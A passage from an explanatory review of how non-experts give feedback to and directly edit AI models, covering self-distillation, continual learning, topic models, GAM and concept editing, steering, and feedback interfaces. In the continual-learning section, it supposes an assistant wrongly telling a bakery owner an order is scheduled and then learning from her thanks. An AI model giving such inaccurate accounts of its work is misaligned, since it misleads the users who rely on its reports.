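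This reply to Liu and colleagues has a problem. In the real chats, a revision counts as fixed if it does what the user's feedback asked for, and only one of the two models had that feedback when it made its attempt. That model's attempt should do better on this test even if the user was mistaken. The judge in the comparison instead assessed whether the revision suited the original request. A judge given only Ruth's order could reasonably prefer "Dear Mrs Carter".

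The measure of success also agreed poorly with human judgement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. On 63 real examples, kappa was only 0.24. If a person and the judge each called 80% of revisions successful, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they actually agreed about 76% of the time. The figures of 89% and 53% are therefore rough. The annotators also couldn't rule out that a revision had fixed one thing and broken another.

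The paper's other experiment is stronger. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model plant a single error in good answers to difficult questions, for example by reversing a condition in a program, and write a short comment like one a hurried user might type. The right correction was known in advance, and kappa was 0.81. Comments raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 49% to 81% for Qwen3-8B. Even a comment such as "Nope" raised Qwen3-8B's share by about 10 percentage points. Naming the problem added about 17 points, and explaining the solution added 32.

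The judge had trouble here too. When Gemini 3 Flash removed the planted error only in the revision it made with feedback, the judge chose that revision just 55% of the time. Yet when the judge compared an original answer with the same answer plus an error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. Models revising without feedback more often polished an answer's style, and the judge seems to have favoured that polish over the correction.

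The planted errors show that comments can contain information a model lacks, and that automated judges can miss the benefit. But those comments were correct by design, so they don't show how often real users are right. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train any models. They expect the same bias to affect tests of trained models. It may have lowered the WildBench scores, since GPT-4 graded those answers without seeing the users' complaints, but it probably doesn't explain a fall of 20 points.

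### Deciding what should change for everyone

Even correct feedback, like the request for a vegan pasta recipe, may apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to screen real feedback, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone. A human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of the model's decisions.

The self-distillation update makes formal words less likely in reply to messages like Ruth's, whoever owns the bakery. A developer could train a separate adapter (a small set of extra parameters that works alongside the unchanged model) for each user, so that the owner's comments would affect only her own assistant. But she would still need it to use different tones with Ruth and the tax office.

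*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) separates the changes according to what the original request required. The method first splits a message into parts. Suppose the owner writes, "Ruth said Saturday, not Friday. Don't be so stiff with people we've known for years. And can you find me a cheaper flour supplier?"

| Part of the message | Role | What the model learns |
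|---|---|---|
| Saturday, not Friday | Fix: every valid reply must get this right | A change to its default behaviour |
| Don't be so stiff | Refinement: a valid reply could do without it | A change that applies only in some cases |
| Find a cheaper supplier | Neither: this is a new request | Nothing |

The model being trained sorts the feedback itself. In a set of real feedback, Qwen3-8B classed 19.4% of the parts as fixes, 42.9% as refinements and 37.7% as neither. Only the fixes justified a change to the model's defaults.

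One adapter learns the fixes by self-distillation, with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p_i^{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_i^{\text{fix}}\big) + \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(p_i^{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_i^{\text{old}}\big)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. At token $i$ of an $n$-token reply, $p_i^{\text{new}}$ is the probability distribution from the model being trained, $p_i^{\text{fix}}$ is the original model's distribution with the fixes in its context, and $p_i^{\text{old}}$ is the original model's distribution without them. The first term trains the model to make the correction, and the second discourages other changes.

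A second adapter handles refinements. It reads the request and the finished draft, then either leaves the draft alone or writes an instruction such as "use a warmer tone", which the first adapter uses to revise the draft. The second adapter needs training examples in which the draft is left alone. Without them, the larger of the two models that Li and colleagues tested scored 57.6% on IFEval instead of 69.7%.

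They compared their method with Kleine Buening and colleagues' on MemoryBench, a test of how well models learn from past feedback:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Self-distillation from whole messages | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| Fixes only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| Fixes and refinements | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Sorting the feedback helped considerably, but a language model wrote the feedback in this test. Li and colleagues found relevant, specific and actionable feedback in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. Training on real feedback produced smaller gains. Ministral3-14B improved by 3.8 points on IFEval, 2.5 on AlpacaEval, and about 1 on new requests from the same source as the training chats. The difference in quality is also a reason to be cautious about personalisation results from simulated users.

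The second adapter's output depends on the request and the draft, not on who is asking. If two bakeries share the adapter and only one likes first names, it can suit both only if the input includes their preferences.

### When learning every day makes a model worse

The owner would want her assistant to keep learning for years, but most experiments update a model only once or a few times. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small models through 127 runs of up to 365 simulated days. Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online store. Each day, a model with 0.6 billion parameters tried 30 shopping tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night, the model trained on the attempts that some judge had accepted. This method imitates accepted attempts and doesn't assign credit to individual words, so the results may not carry over fully to self-distillation.

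The models began with a score of about 13 out of 100. What happened next depended on who chose the lessons:

| Who chose the lessons | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| The store's true score | 64 on day 14 | 61 on day 365 |
| The model itself, with the user's reaction in view | 52 around day 6 | 15 on day 14, 5 on day 365 |
| A separate model that read the user's reaction | Two runs at 55 and 57 on day 14, three at 0–3 | Not continued |
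| A stricter version of that model | Four runs at 53–60 on day 14, one at 0 | Four runs at 9–22 on day 60, one at 0 |

Politeness caused the three collapses in the third row. For example, a simulated shopper wanted loafers, and the model bought nothing. The shopper wrote, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The model that read reactions gave this the top score, so the shopping model learned from the failure. Each of the three runs learned from one to three such failures on the first night and never recovered. A model that has learned to buy nothing fails more often, receives more polite thanks, and learns from those failures too. By the end, at least 96% of the examples these runs had learned from were failures.

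The stricter version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored silence, sarcasm and thanks for trying. On recorded reactions, it counted 1.0% of polite complaints and cases of people giving up as successes, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. But it also accepted fewer genuine approvals, which left the model with few lessons. Four runs did well for two weeks and then declined, even though their lessons remained mostly correct, so filtering out bad feedback was necessary but not enough.

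Across 97 two-week runs in the store, those with a larger share of failures among the model's lessons usually ended with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean they always did. However, the task was narrow. The models mainly learned to complete a purchase at all, and hardly got better at choosing products. Losing that one habit was enough to bring the score down to almost nothing, and a larger model with more varied work might decline less sharply.

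Kleine Buening and colleagues saw no such decline when they taught Qwen3-8B three compatible preferences in turn over 1,500 exchanges. The model kept the earlier preferences as it learned new ones. Fifty days in the store involved a similar number of exchanges, but the simulated users in their study had clear tastes and didn't politely thank the model when it failed.

Honest users can also be wrong about what happened. Kongsilp ran a second test in customer service, where the simulated customer could read the conversation but not the company's database. The stricter judge read the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it chose were failures that customers had thanked the model for. At the bakery, the assistant might tell the owner that Ruth's sourdoughs are on Saturday's baking list when they aren't. The owner may well type "Lovely, thanks", and the assistant would train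 on the mistake that night.

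## Letting non-experts change the model directly

The methods so far use feedback to train the model. In direct manipulation, a person instead changes one of the model's features, concepts or parameters by hand, so nobody has to retrain it on new data or a new loss. Chen and colleagues treat this as the extreme case of restricting the model's parameter values, because the only values permitted are those of the model the person has made.

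When people edit a model directly, software doesn't have to interpret their comments, but they have to know what the edited part does. If the email assistant had a formality setting that also affected whether it confirmed prices in writing, the bakery owner could easily turn it down and not discover the side effect for a month. Chen and colleagues note that such edits have traditionally required technical users, although easier-to-use tools are appearing. How much an editor needs to know depends largely on how readable the model is.

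### Adding and removing words in a topic model

A topic model sorts a collection of documents into themes without labels. It represents each theme, or topic, as a list of words that tend to occur together. A list that begins "game, season, team, coach" is obviously about sport, so non-experts can often see when a word doesn't belong.

In *The Human Touch*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2017) showed 20 topics from New York Times articles to ten people who knew nothing about topic models and asked them how to improve the topics. They then built an interface for the most popular changes, and 90 people used it online.

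| Change | Suggestions in the interviews | Average uses per topic online |
|---|---|---|
| Add words | 57 | 2.1 |
| Remove words | 25 | 5.6 |
| Change the order of words | 16 | 3.5 |
| Remove documents | 15 | 5.5 |
| Merge words or join them into phrases | 9 | 1.3 |
| Split a topic | 9 | 0.9 |

When people only had to describe the changes they wanted, they mostly asked for more words, but when they had to make the changes themselves, they mostly removed things, which took one click. Lee and colleagues paid the online participants for finishing the task, which may also have encouraged quick edits.

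Some earlier systems let users set a numerical weight for each word. The interviewees wanted to move a word up or down the list instead, which fits wider evidence that people find weights hard to set.

People can misread even a list of words. Three of the ten interviewees thought a topic about art concerned someone called "Mr. Jan". The articles all came from January 2007, and "jan" was short for the month. An editor who made this mistake might move "jan" to the top of the list.

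### When the model doesn't obey

Lee and colleagues' online interface changed what people saw but not the model. *Designing for the Human in the Loop* (Renner, 2020) describes a study with a working system, which Renner and her colleagues first published in 2018. Twelve people, nine of them new to topic models, used the system to reorganise 9,178 Twitter complaints about airlines.

The system repeatedly assigns each occurrence of a word to a topic. The chance that word $w$ in document $d$ goes to topic $t$ is

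$$P(t) \propto (n_{d,t} + \alpha_{d,t})\,\frac{n_{w,t} + \beta_{w,t}}{N_t}$$

Here $n_{d,t}$ is the number of words in the document that already belong to the topic, $n_{w,t}$ is the number of times the word belongs to it across all documents, and $N_t$ adjusts for the topic's size. The terms $\alpha_{d,t}$ and $\beta_{w,t}$ are small extra counts that users' edits change. If someone removes a word from a topic, the system sets $\beta_{w,t}$ close to zero. If someone moves a word with a count of 6 above a word with a count of 10, the system raises the moved word's $\beta_{w,t}$ from 0.01 to 4.01.

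The two words are then tied at 10.01, and the next round of assignments can put either one ahead. This may be why five participants complained that reordering didn't work. One tried to move a word down the list and found that "it just goes back up". Ten people reordered words, but only two of them rated reordering among the most useful edits.

Sometimes there is good reason for a model not to make the full change a user requests. Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2019), in *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?*, compared extra counts with constraints, which influence how words are assigned to topics but can't add occurrences of a word. In their example, a user wants to add "injustice" to a topic about law, where it ranks 1,035th. Extra counts moved it to first place, but constraints moved it only to 631st, because the word was so rare in the articles that even assigning every occurrence to the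 topic wouldn't have raised it further.

Kumar and colleagues measured control by dividing the actual change in rank by the change the user wanted. If the user wanted first place, the constraints scored $404/1{,}034 = 0.39$. But a system that gives users more control also lets them make harmful changes. When simulated users tried to create topics from random words, the two systems with extra counts scored 0.98 and 1.0, while the one with constraints scored 0.08. Constraints usually produced slightly more coherent topics.

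Smith-Renner, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Digging into User Control*, then gave the three systems to 100 people. Those who used the constraints noticed that the system followed their instructions less closely, and they spent less time on the task, perhaps because some gave up. The most common complaint about all three systems was slowness, as updates averaged 15 to 20 seconds. People disagreed about changes they hadn't asked for. One participant thought it was "cool" that a word list updated itself, while another removed a word, found it in a different topic and called this "bad ML".

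After the task, 98% of participants thought they had improved the model, but only 42% had improved its coherence, which the researchers measured by how often a topic's top words appear together in Wikipedia. Wikipedia may be a poor guide to which words belong together in complaints about airlines, so more of the participants may have been right, but their confidence isn't good evidence that they were. *Evaluating Interactive Topic Models in Applied Settings* (Gao, Norkute and Agrawal, 2024) found that people's edits sometimes improved predictions but could also make a model fit its training documents too closely.

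### Redrawing a curve

A generalised additive model predicts an outcome $y$ by adding up a separate contribution from each feature:

$$g(y) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j(x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that an editor can see and redraw. In a model of the risk of dying, $x_1$ might be a patient's age, and $g$ converts the probability of death $p$ to log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Because the model adds the contributions, a doctor can change the curve for age without altering any other curve.

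Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a tool that lets non-experts change a model directly. They used it on a model that predicts whether patients will die of pneumonia. The model's age curve rises from −0.4 for patients in their twenties to 0.5 for those in their nineties, which multiplies the odds of death by $e^{0.9} \approx 2.5$. Past 100, the curve drops to the level of patients about 30 years younger. The model also predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them sooner. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could therefore deny care to people who needed it.

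The team removed the effect of asthma and raised the risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger ones. The change for the oldest patients lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004. But it affected 28 patients in the sample, and it made the model wrongly predict death for two of them. The 28 were disproportionately women, who tend to live longer. An editor who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the two errors and the disproportionate effect on women.

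It is less clear that doctors could do this alone. A machine learning researcher made the pneumonia edits after discussing them with a doctor. In a second case, a doctor edited a model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but discussed the edits with three other researchers on a call. Both doctors belonged to the research team. All seven participants in the separate user study gave the tool the top score for enjoyment, but they were data scientists who already built such models.

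Experts who can read a curve may still disagree about what it should look like. In the user study, a model of loan repayment gave a lower score to applicants with almost no debt. Five of the seven data scientists thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one explaining that "we do not want a model to punish people with no debt." Another wanted to consult finance experts before changing anything.

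For the bakery, an additive model could have a curve showing how an email's warmth depends on how long someone has been a customer. The owner could raise the curve from two years onwards without knowing the formula. She would still have to decide whether warmth should keep increasing after ten years.

### Correcting a named concept

Images and free text don't come with a few readable features like age, so concept bottleneck models add a readable stage. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes how the model first predicts a set of named concepts from the input, then uses those predictions to reach its answer. If a concept is wrong, a person can replace its value and the software recalculates the answer. In an example from *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a model wrongly detects dots in a picture of unmarked skin, and the user changes that concept from 1 to 0.

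Suppose the bakery's assistant used two concepts to choose between a warm and a formal tone: whether the bakery has known the customer for years ($c_1$) and whether the message is a routine order ($c_2$). The chance of a warm tone might be

$$p = \sigma(-3 + 4c_1 + c_2)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For Ruth's message, the model predicts $c_1 = 0.1$ and $c_2 = 0.9$, so $p = \sigma(-1.7) = 0.15$ and the assistant chooses the formal tone. The owner changes $c_1$ to 1. Now $p = \sigma(1.9) = 0.87$, and the assistant writes a warm reply.

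This correction fixes only one email. The part of the model that misjudged Ruth is unchanged and may well misjudge her next order. To make a lasting change, a developer could save the correction as a training label. The owner could instead change the weight of 4, but would then face the difficulty of choosing numbers again.

Corrections also don't always improve the answer. In one test in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, they improved accuracy except when researchers had trained both stages together. In that kind of training, the second stage learns from the first stage's guesses. If those guesses rarely go above 0.4, the model may not respond sensibly when a person enters a 1. The model's ordinary accuracy didn't predict how well it would respond to corrections.

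*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested corrections on a much larger scale by strengthening every concept labelled as present in an image:

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | 81.7% | 87.1% | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| CUB (birds) | 76.5% | 83.2% | 60.7% | 9.9% |

So even edits based on the labels turned almost one in ten right answers about birds into wrong ones. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of concepts with a plain-language caption, which should be easier for non-experts to edit. Adding one concept to each caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the kinds of images the model most often got wrong. But the researchers took that concept from the image's correct category, so the gain depends on the editor knowing which details identify,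 say, a particular flower.

There is less evidence about what people do with these controls. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), lay users with an accurate model changed concepts mostly to explore how it worked, and less often to correct errors. The paper warns that exploring this way may be impractical or may not occur to some users. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and finds some evidence that lay users and a model do better together when users can change concepts, particularly if the model is not very accurate. A related experiment with dermatology specialists had no group working without AI, so it couldn't show how much the controls helped.

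### Patches in plain language

Nobody can find a parameter in a large language model that represents "formal with old customers". Researchers have changed the style of generated text by manipulating a model's neurons, but Wang and colleagues warn that these edits affect only a small part of its behaviour and are likely to have unknown effects. Other methods let people use words or a slider while software changes what happens inside the model.

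Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, used if-then statements such as "if a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative". They trained a model to make two separate judgements, whether a patch applies to an input and what the answer should be if it does. The final prediction combines them:

$$p_{\text{new}} = g\,p_{\text{patch}} + (1-g)\,p_{\text{old}}$$

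Here $g$ is the estimated probability that the patch applies, $p_{\text{patch}}$ is the prediction that takes the patch into account, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the original prediction.

For example, the small model that flags stiff drafts gave the letter to Ruth only a 0.2 chance of being stiff. The owner writes, "If a draft says 'acknowledge receipt', it is stiff." If $g$ is 0.9 and $p_{\text{patch}}$ is 0.95, the new prediction for the letter is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.88$. For a draft without the phrase, $g$ might be 0.05, and a prediction of 0.2 would rise only to 0.24.

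Murty and colleagues used a small amount of synthetic data to train the model to use patches, and it could then apply new patches to real text. One to seven patches raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 points on different parts of a set of reviews. Ordinary fine-tuning could need as many as 100 labelled examples to match a small set of patches.

A patch is easy to read, and a developer can inspect $g$ to see where the model applies it. But the tests involved sorting text into categories rather than writing it, and Murty and colleagues designed the patches for developers. To write a good patch, the owner would have to turn her complaint into a condition that the model can check. "If the draft is too stiff for the customer, make it warmer" would still leave the model with the hard part, which is judging whether a draft is too stiff.

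### Sliders inside a language model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Unlike parameters, these change with every input. To build a warmth slider, a developer could run warm and stiff emails through the model and subtract the average activations for the stiff emails from those for the warm ones:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{warm}} - \bar{h}_{\text{stiff}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

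Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $v$ is the direction from stiff to warm, and $\alpha$ is the position of the slider. If the layer had only two activations, the averages might be (3, 1) for warm emails and (1, 2) for stiff ones, so $v = (2, -1)$. Setting the slider to 0.5 would then change activations of (1.2, 1.8) to (2.2, 1.3).

The owner sees only a slider marked "warmth", although the direction contains every average difference between the two sets of emails. If the warm emails were also shorter, moving the slider may shorten her replies. The slider will also affect every email unless someone adds a rule for when to use it.

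Tests have had mixed results. In *Evaluating Feature Steering*, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) adjusted 29 features related to social bias inside Claude 3 Sonnet. Within a moderate range, they could change the model's answers without much harm to its abilities, but beyond that range its abilities declined. Some features also affected kinds of bias that their names didn't suggest. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of a steering vector varied greatly from one input to another. For several concepts, the effect also failed to carry over after reasonable changes to the prompt.

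*AxBench* (2025) compared many ways of steering language models, and asking for the wanted behaviour in the prompt worked better than all the methods that changed activations. The models tested are now old, so the size of the effects may have changed. But these results give the owner little reason to prefer a slider to typing her comment, except that a slider is quicker to adjust and doesn't take up space in the input.

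### From a description to new parameters

In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a network that reads a task description and produces parameter changes for a language model. It does this in one pass, without collecting examples or fine-tuning the language model for the new task.

The network doesn't have to produce a new value for every parameter. It writes an adapter in a compact form called LoRA, which changes a table of parameters $W$ by adding the product of two much thinner tables:

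$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a $B$ with 8 columns and an $A$ with 8 rows contain 65,536 in total.

The network learns from tasks that already have a description and either an adapter or training examples. After training on nine adapters, it reproduced them well enough to match their performance on the corresponding tests. After training on many more tasks, it also produced useful adapters for tasks it hadn't seen.

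Of these methods, this one is closest to what the owner wants, since she would type a sentence and get a changed model. But the tests mostly used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and a language model wrote the descriptions used in training. "Don't be so stiff with people we've known for years" is vaguer than a description of a mathematics test. If the adapter also made the assistant careless about dates, the owner couldn't tell from its 65,536 numbers.

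### Advice that becomes training data

*LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) starts from an explanation of an opaque model's decision. Software can produce this explanation by fitting a simple, readable model to the opaque model's behaviour on similar inputs. The explanation might show that the phrase "acknowledge receipt" counted slightly in favour of a draft. If the owner responds that the phrase should count against a draft, the software finds other drafts that contain it, labels them as bad and retrains the opaque model on them.

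The owner's advice works much like a labelling function, although to her this looks like direct manipulation. It can go wrong in the same way, because some drafts with the phrase may be good letters to a hotel. The retrained model also might not follow the advice exactly, since it is learning from other examples at the same time.

The researchers tested the method on 70 models for classifying images and recommending texts. It improved accuracy on images compared with a strong alternative. In a user study of a website that recommends scientific papers, it made people feel more in control, more trusting and more satisfied. Such feelings can't replace a check of the recommendations, since nearly everyone in the topic-model experiment thought they had improved the model.

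### Does this remove the need for expertise?

These methods let people change a model without understanding its parameters. The owner can write a patch without knowing what a gradient is, and a doctor can redraw a curve without writing code. This is progress, because the email depends more on what the owner knows about Ruth than on any knowledge of neural networks.

But someone still has to decide how the bakery owner's words or slider movements change the model. A developer chooses the slider's range and the emails that define "warmth." Whoever trained the network behind *Text-to-LoRA* chose the tasks used to teach it what descriptions mean. If those choices don't suit a bakery, the owner can't tell from the control.

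How well she can check a change depends on what kind of change it is. She can read a patch and, with a little help, see which emails it applies to. With a slider or a generated adapter, she can only compare emails from before and after the change. She would need to include some unrelated to her complaint, such as a reply to a new customer or a reminder about an unpaid bill. A machine learning engineer would know to do this, but the owner may see a friendlier letter to Ruth and stop checking.

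## Designing feedback interfaces for non-experts

A good interface can check some of the things the bakery owner wouldn't think to check. It also affects what she tells the assistant, because people respond to the boxes, buttons and explanations in front of them.

### An open box or a list of options

Chen and colleagues distinguish open-ended prompts, which let people write anything, from forced-choice prompts, which ask them to pick or rank given options. To answer an open-ended prompt, people have to work out which part of the model's behaviour matters and describe it in a way that someone can use. Some answers, such as "I don't really trust it", may lead to no change. Forced-choice answers are easier to use, but the designer has to know which options to include. If the only options are "too long", "wrong details" and "bad spelling", someone who finds the model's writing stiff can't report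 it.

Both kinds of prompt can ask about a single case or the whole task:

| | One email | All emails |
|---|---|---|
| Open | "How would you have written this?" | "What should the assistant do differently?" |
| Fixed | "Which is better here, 'Hi Ruth' or 'Dear Mrs Carter'?" | "Should the greeting depend on how long you've known the customer or on how formally they write?" |

Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that divides points on a plane into two groups. An expert can write that the model should ignore a point's height, choose that rule from two options, or label one well-chosen point. All three can lead to the same model. A fixed question can therefore replace a written comment, provided someone has already thought of the right question.

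Fixed options can also yield a lot of data quickly. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes how people ranked four to nine answers at a time to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ranking nine answers gives $9 \times 8 / 2 = 36$ comparisons, but at most $\log_2 9! \approx 18.5$ bits of information, because many of the comparisons follow from others. If the first answer beats the second and the second beats the third, then the first also beats the third.

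A hybrid interface asks for a quick rating, then one targeted question. The best question is about whatever is most uncertain. Suppose the owner clicks thumbs-down, and the software estimates a 50% chance that she dislikes the tone, 30% the length and 20% a factual mistake. "Was it the tone?" would provide 1 bit of information, while "Was a fact wrong?" would provide only 0.72. Once her typed comment has identified the tone as the problem, the software should ask about scope instead, with a question such as "Should this apply to reminders about unpaid bills too?"

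People sometimes combine feedback methods on their own. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), 37 people who couldn't program made personal filters for social media by labelling examples, writing rules or prompting a language model. Prompting produced the best filters, but the method participants preferred to start with depended on the context, and they had trouble refining their filters whichever method they used. To improve their prompts, some added examples or made the wording more like rules.

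### What to show before asking

The interface could also explain a draft before asking for feedback, perhaps by highlighting the words in Ruth's message that led to a formal reply. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested how explanations affect people in two experiments with 180 online participants each. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning.

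Participants in one study imagined sorting their boss's email with the help of a model that had labelled 20 messages as about hockey or baseball. Half saw the three words that most influenced each label. A third could give the model no feedback, a third could confirm or correct its labels, and a third could name three words it should use instead.

In the first experiment, the model had learned from only 16 emails and was 76.5% accurate. The table shows how many participants agreed that using it would frustrate them:

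| | No feedback | Correcting labels | Naming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

Participants were most frustrated when they saw an explanation but couldn't respond to it. However, explanations raised frustration by at least 23 points in every column, even among people who could respond. Participants' comments suggest the main reason was the model's poor quality, which the highlighted words made obvious.

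With a model that was 94.4% accurate, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected users' frustration. But people who had to name useful words without seeing which words the model used trusted it less than people who saw no explanations and gave no feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues therefore advise designers to offer explanations and detailed feedback together.

After the first experiment, the researchers applied each person's feedback to the model. Naming words raised its average accuracy to 86.2%, and correcting labels raised it to 83.6%. Explanations, which are meant to help people give better feedback, changed these gains by less than 0.2 points.

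Participants never saw the updated model, but many expected it to improve. Of those who had given feedback, 82% thought it would now correctly label an email it had got wrong, as did 53% of those who had given none. One participant thought the model would "take what it did wrong, learn from it, and apply it". Only 13% of the people who gave no feedback explained that the model had nothing to learn from.

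The bakery owner might similarly assume that deleting a stiff draft teaches the assistant to be warmer. The interface should tell her whether her comment will change only this draft, go into a saved note or become training data.

When outputs are long, people may need help reading them more than they need an explanation of the model. *DxHF* (2025) presents a tool that splits two answers into claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws lines between similar ones. This could help someone compare two medical answers, but it is hardly necessary for a four-line email.

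### Turning reactions into written rules

To write a rule for a chatbot, people have to put their reaction into words and then phrase it as an instruction. Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) built ConstitutionMaker, a tool that helps with both steps.

The chatbot offers three replies at each turn, and the user can praise, criticise or rewrite any of them. When the user praises or criticises a reply, a language model suggests three possible reasons, and the user picks one or writes another. The language model then turns the reason into a rule and adds it to the chatbot's prompt, so the chatbot's parameters don't change. The bakery owner could criticise the letter to Ruth, choose "too formal for a regular customer" and get the rule "When replying to a regular customer, use their first name."

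Fourteen employees of a large technology company spent 20 minutes with the tool and 20 minutes with a simpler version that showed one reply at a time and left them to write their own rules.

| | Full tool | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to turn feedback into rules (out of 7) | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Rules guide the chatbot effectively (out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Mental effort (out of 7) | 3.0 | 5.2 |
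| Rules written per chatbot | 6.8 | 4.4 |

Twelve of the 14 participants preferred the full tool. But it differed from the simpler version in two ways, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing three replies. One participant said that without alternatives, "I don't know what I'm missing." All the participants had written prompts before, so true non-experts might need more help. Petridis and colleagues measured ratings and counted rules but didn't test whether the chatbots improved.

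Participants usually accepted a suggested reason for praise (37 of 40 times) but wrote their own reason for criticism (20 of 28 times). Suggestions can help people express a vague dislike. One participant who was unhappy with a pizza recommendation said they gave him "at least one of many potential reasons". But people might also choose a plausible suggestion over their real reason. If the first suggestion for Ruth's letter were "too long", a busy owner might click it even if the real problem were something else.

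Translating feedback into rules can also go wrong. One participant praised a travel chatbot for asking about the budget, and the resulting rule made it ask only about the budget. People who wrote their own rules tended to write vague ones, such as "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences", which often had no effect. Rules could also conflict. When one person asked for at least ten recommendations and later for only one, the chatbot alternated between the two.

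### Letting the model ask the questions

With ConstitutionMaker, people react to what they happen to see. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had the model ask the questions, so that it could raise cases the person hadn't considered. They describe the aim as keeping this total low:

$$\alpha\, C(s) + \beta\, D(s)$$

Here $s$ is the information a person gives, $C(s)$ is the time and effort it takes to give it, and $D(s)$ measures how far the model's choices then differ from the person's. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each matters. Another question is worth asking only if it is expected to reduce $\beta D$ by more than it increases $\alpha C$. If the owner would spend a minute to prevent two badly pitched emails in every hundred, a question that takes her 30 seconds should prevent at least one per hundred.

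In the experiment, 388 participants each spent up to five minutes giving information. Some answered GPT-4's questions, which were yes-or-no questions, open questions, or invented examples to judge. Others wrote a paragraph of instructions or labelled existing examples. The tasks were recommending articles, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept.

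GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer, so if it put 0.8 on "yes" and the person said "no", it scored 0.2. Li and colleagues also measured how the score changed with each minute of questioning, which favours methods that gather useful information early.

Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions of people's choices than written instructions did in all three tasks, though the difference in the bread task could be due to chance. These results are stronger evidence than ratings of a tool because they measure how well the model predicted those choices. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing instructions, and often less.

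Written instructions made predictions about email addresses slightly worse than no information. One participant wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) addresses the same problem by having participants make 15 choices between pairs of email scenarios. They picked the scenario where they would rather have AI write a draft and explained each choice in their own words. Collecting both choices and explanations can reveal when someone's stated rule doesn't match their choices.

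A model's questions could also influence people's answers. Li and colleagues compared the later judgements of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who wrote instructions instead, and found no sign of this.

### Checking the rule before it applies

ConstitutionMaker lets people edit a new rule and replay the conversation to see its effect. The bakery owner also needs to see what the rule will do to other emails. After her comment, a confirmation screen could show this:

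| | |
|---|---|
| Her comment | "Don't be so stiff with people we've known for years." |
| New rule | Use first names and leave out phrases such as "We acknowledge receipt" |
| Applies to | The 64 customers who first ordered at least two years ago |
| Doesn't apply to | Newer customers, suppliers and the tax office |

Below this, the screen could show a few drafts, some of which the rule would change:

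| Email | Before | After | Owner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth orders two loaves | "Dear Mrs Carter, We acknowledge receipt of your order" | "Hi Ruth, two sourdoughs for Saturday, no problem" | Good |
| Ruth's bill is three weeks late | "Dear Mrs Carter, Payment is now overdue" | "Hi Ruth, just a little nudge about your bill!" | No, keep the old one |
| The flour supplier of nine years misses a delivery | "Dear Mr Hughes, We write regarding your delivery" | No change | Make this one friendlier too |
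| A new customer orders a cake | "Dear Mr Shah, Thank you for your order" | No change | Good |

Her answers add old suppliers to the scope and remove unpaid bills. The software can then rewrite the rule and show her the examples again before it saves anything. If a developer later trains the assistant on the rule, these examples can also replace some of the guesses about scope that Stephan and colleagues' method took from GPT-4.

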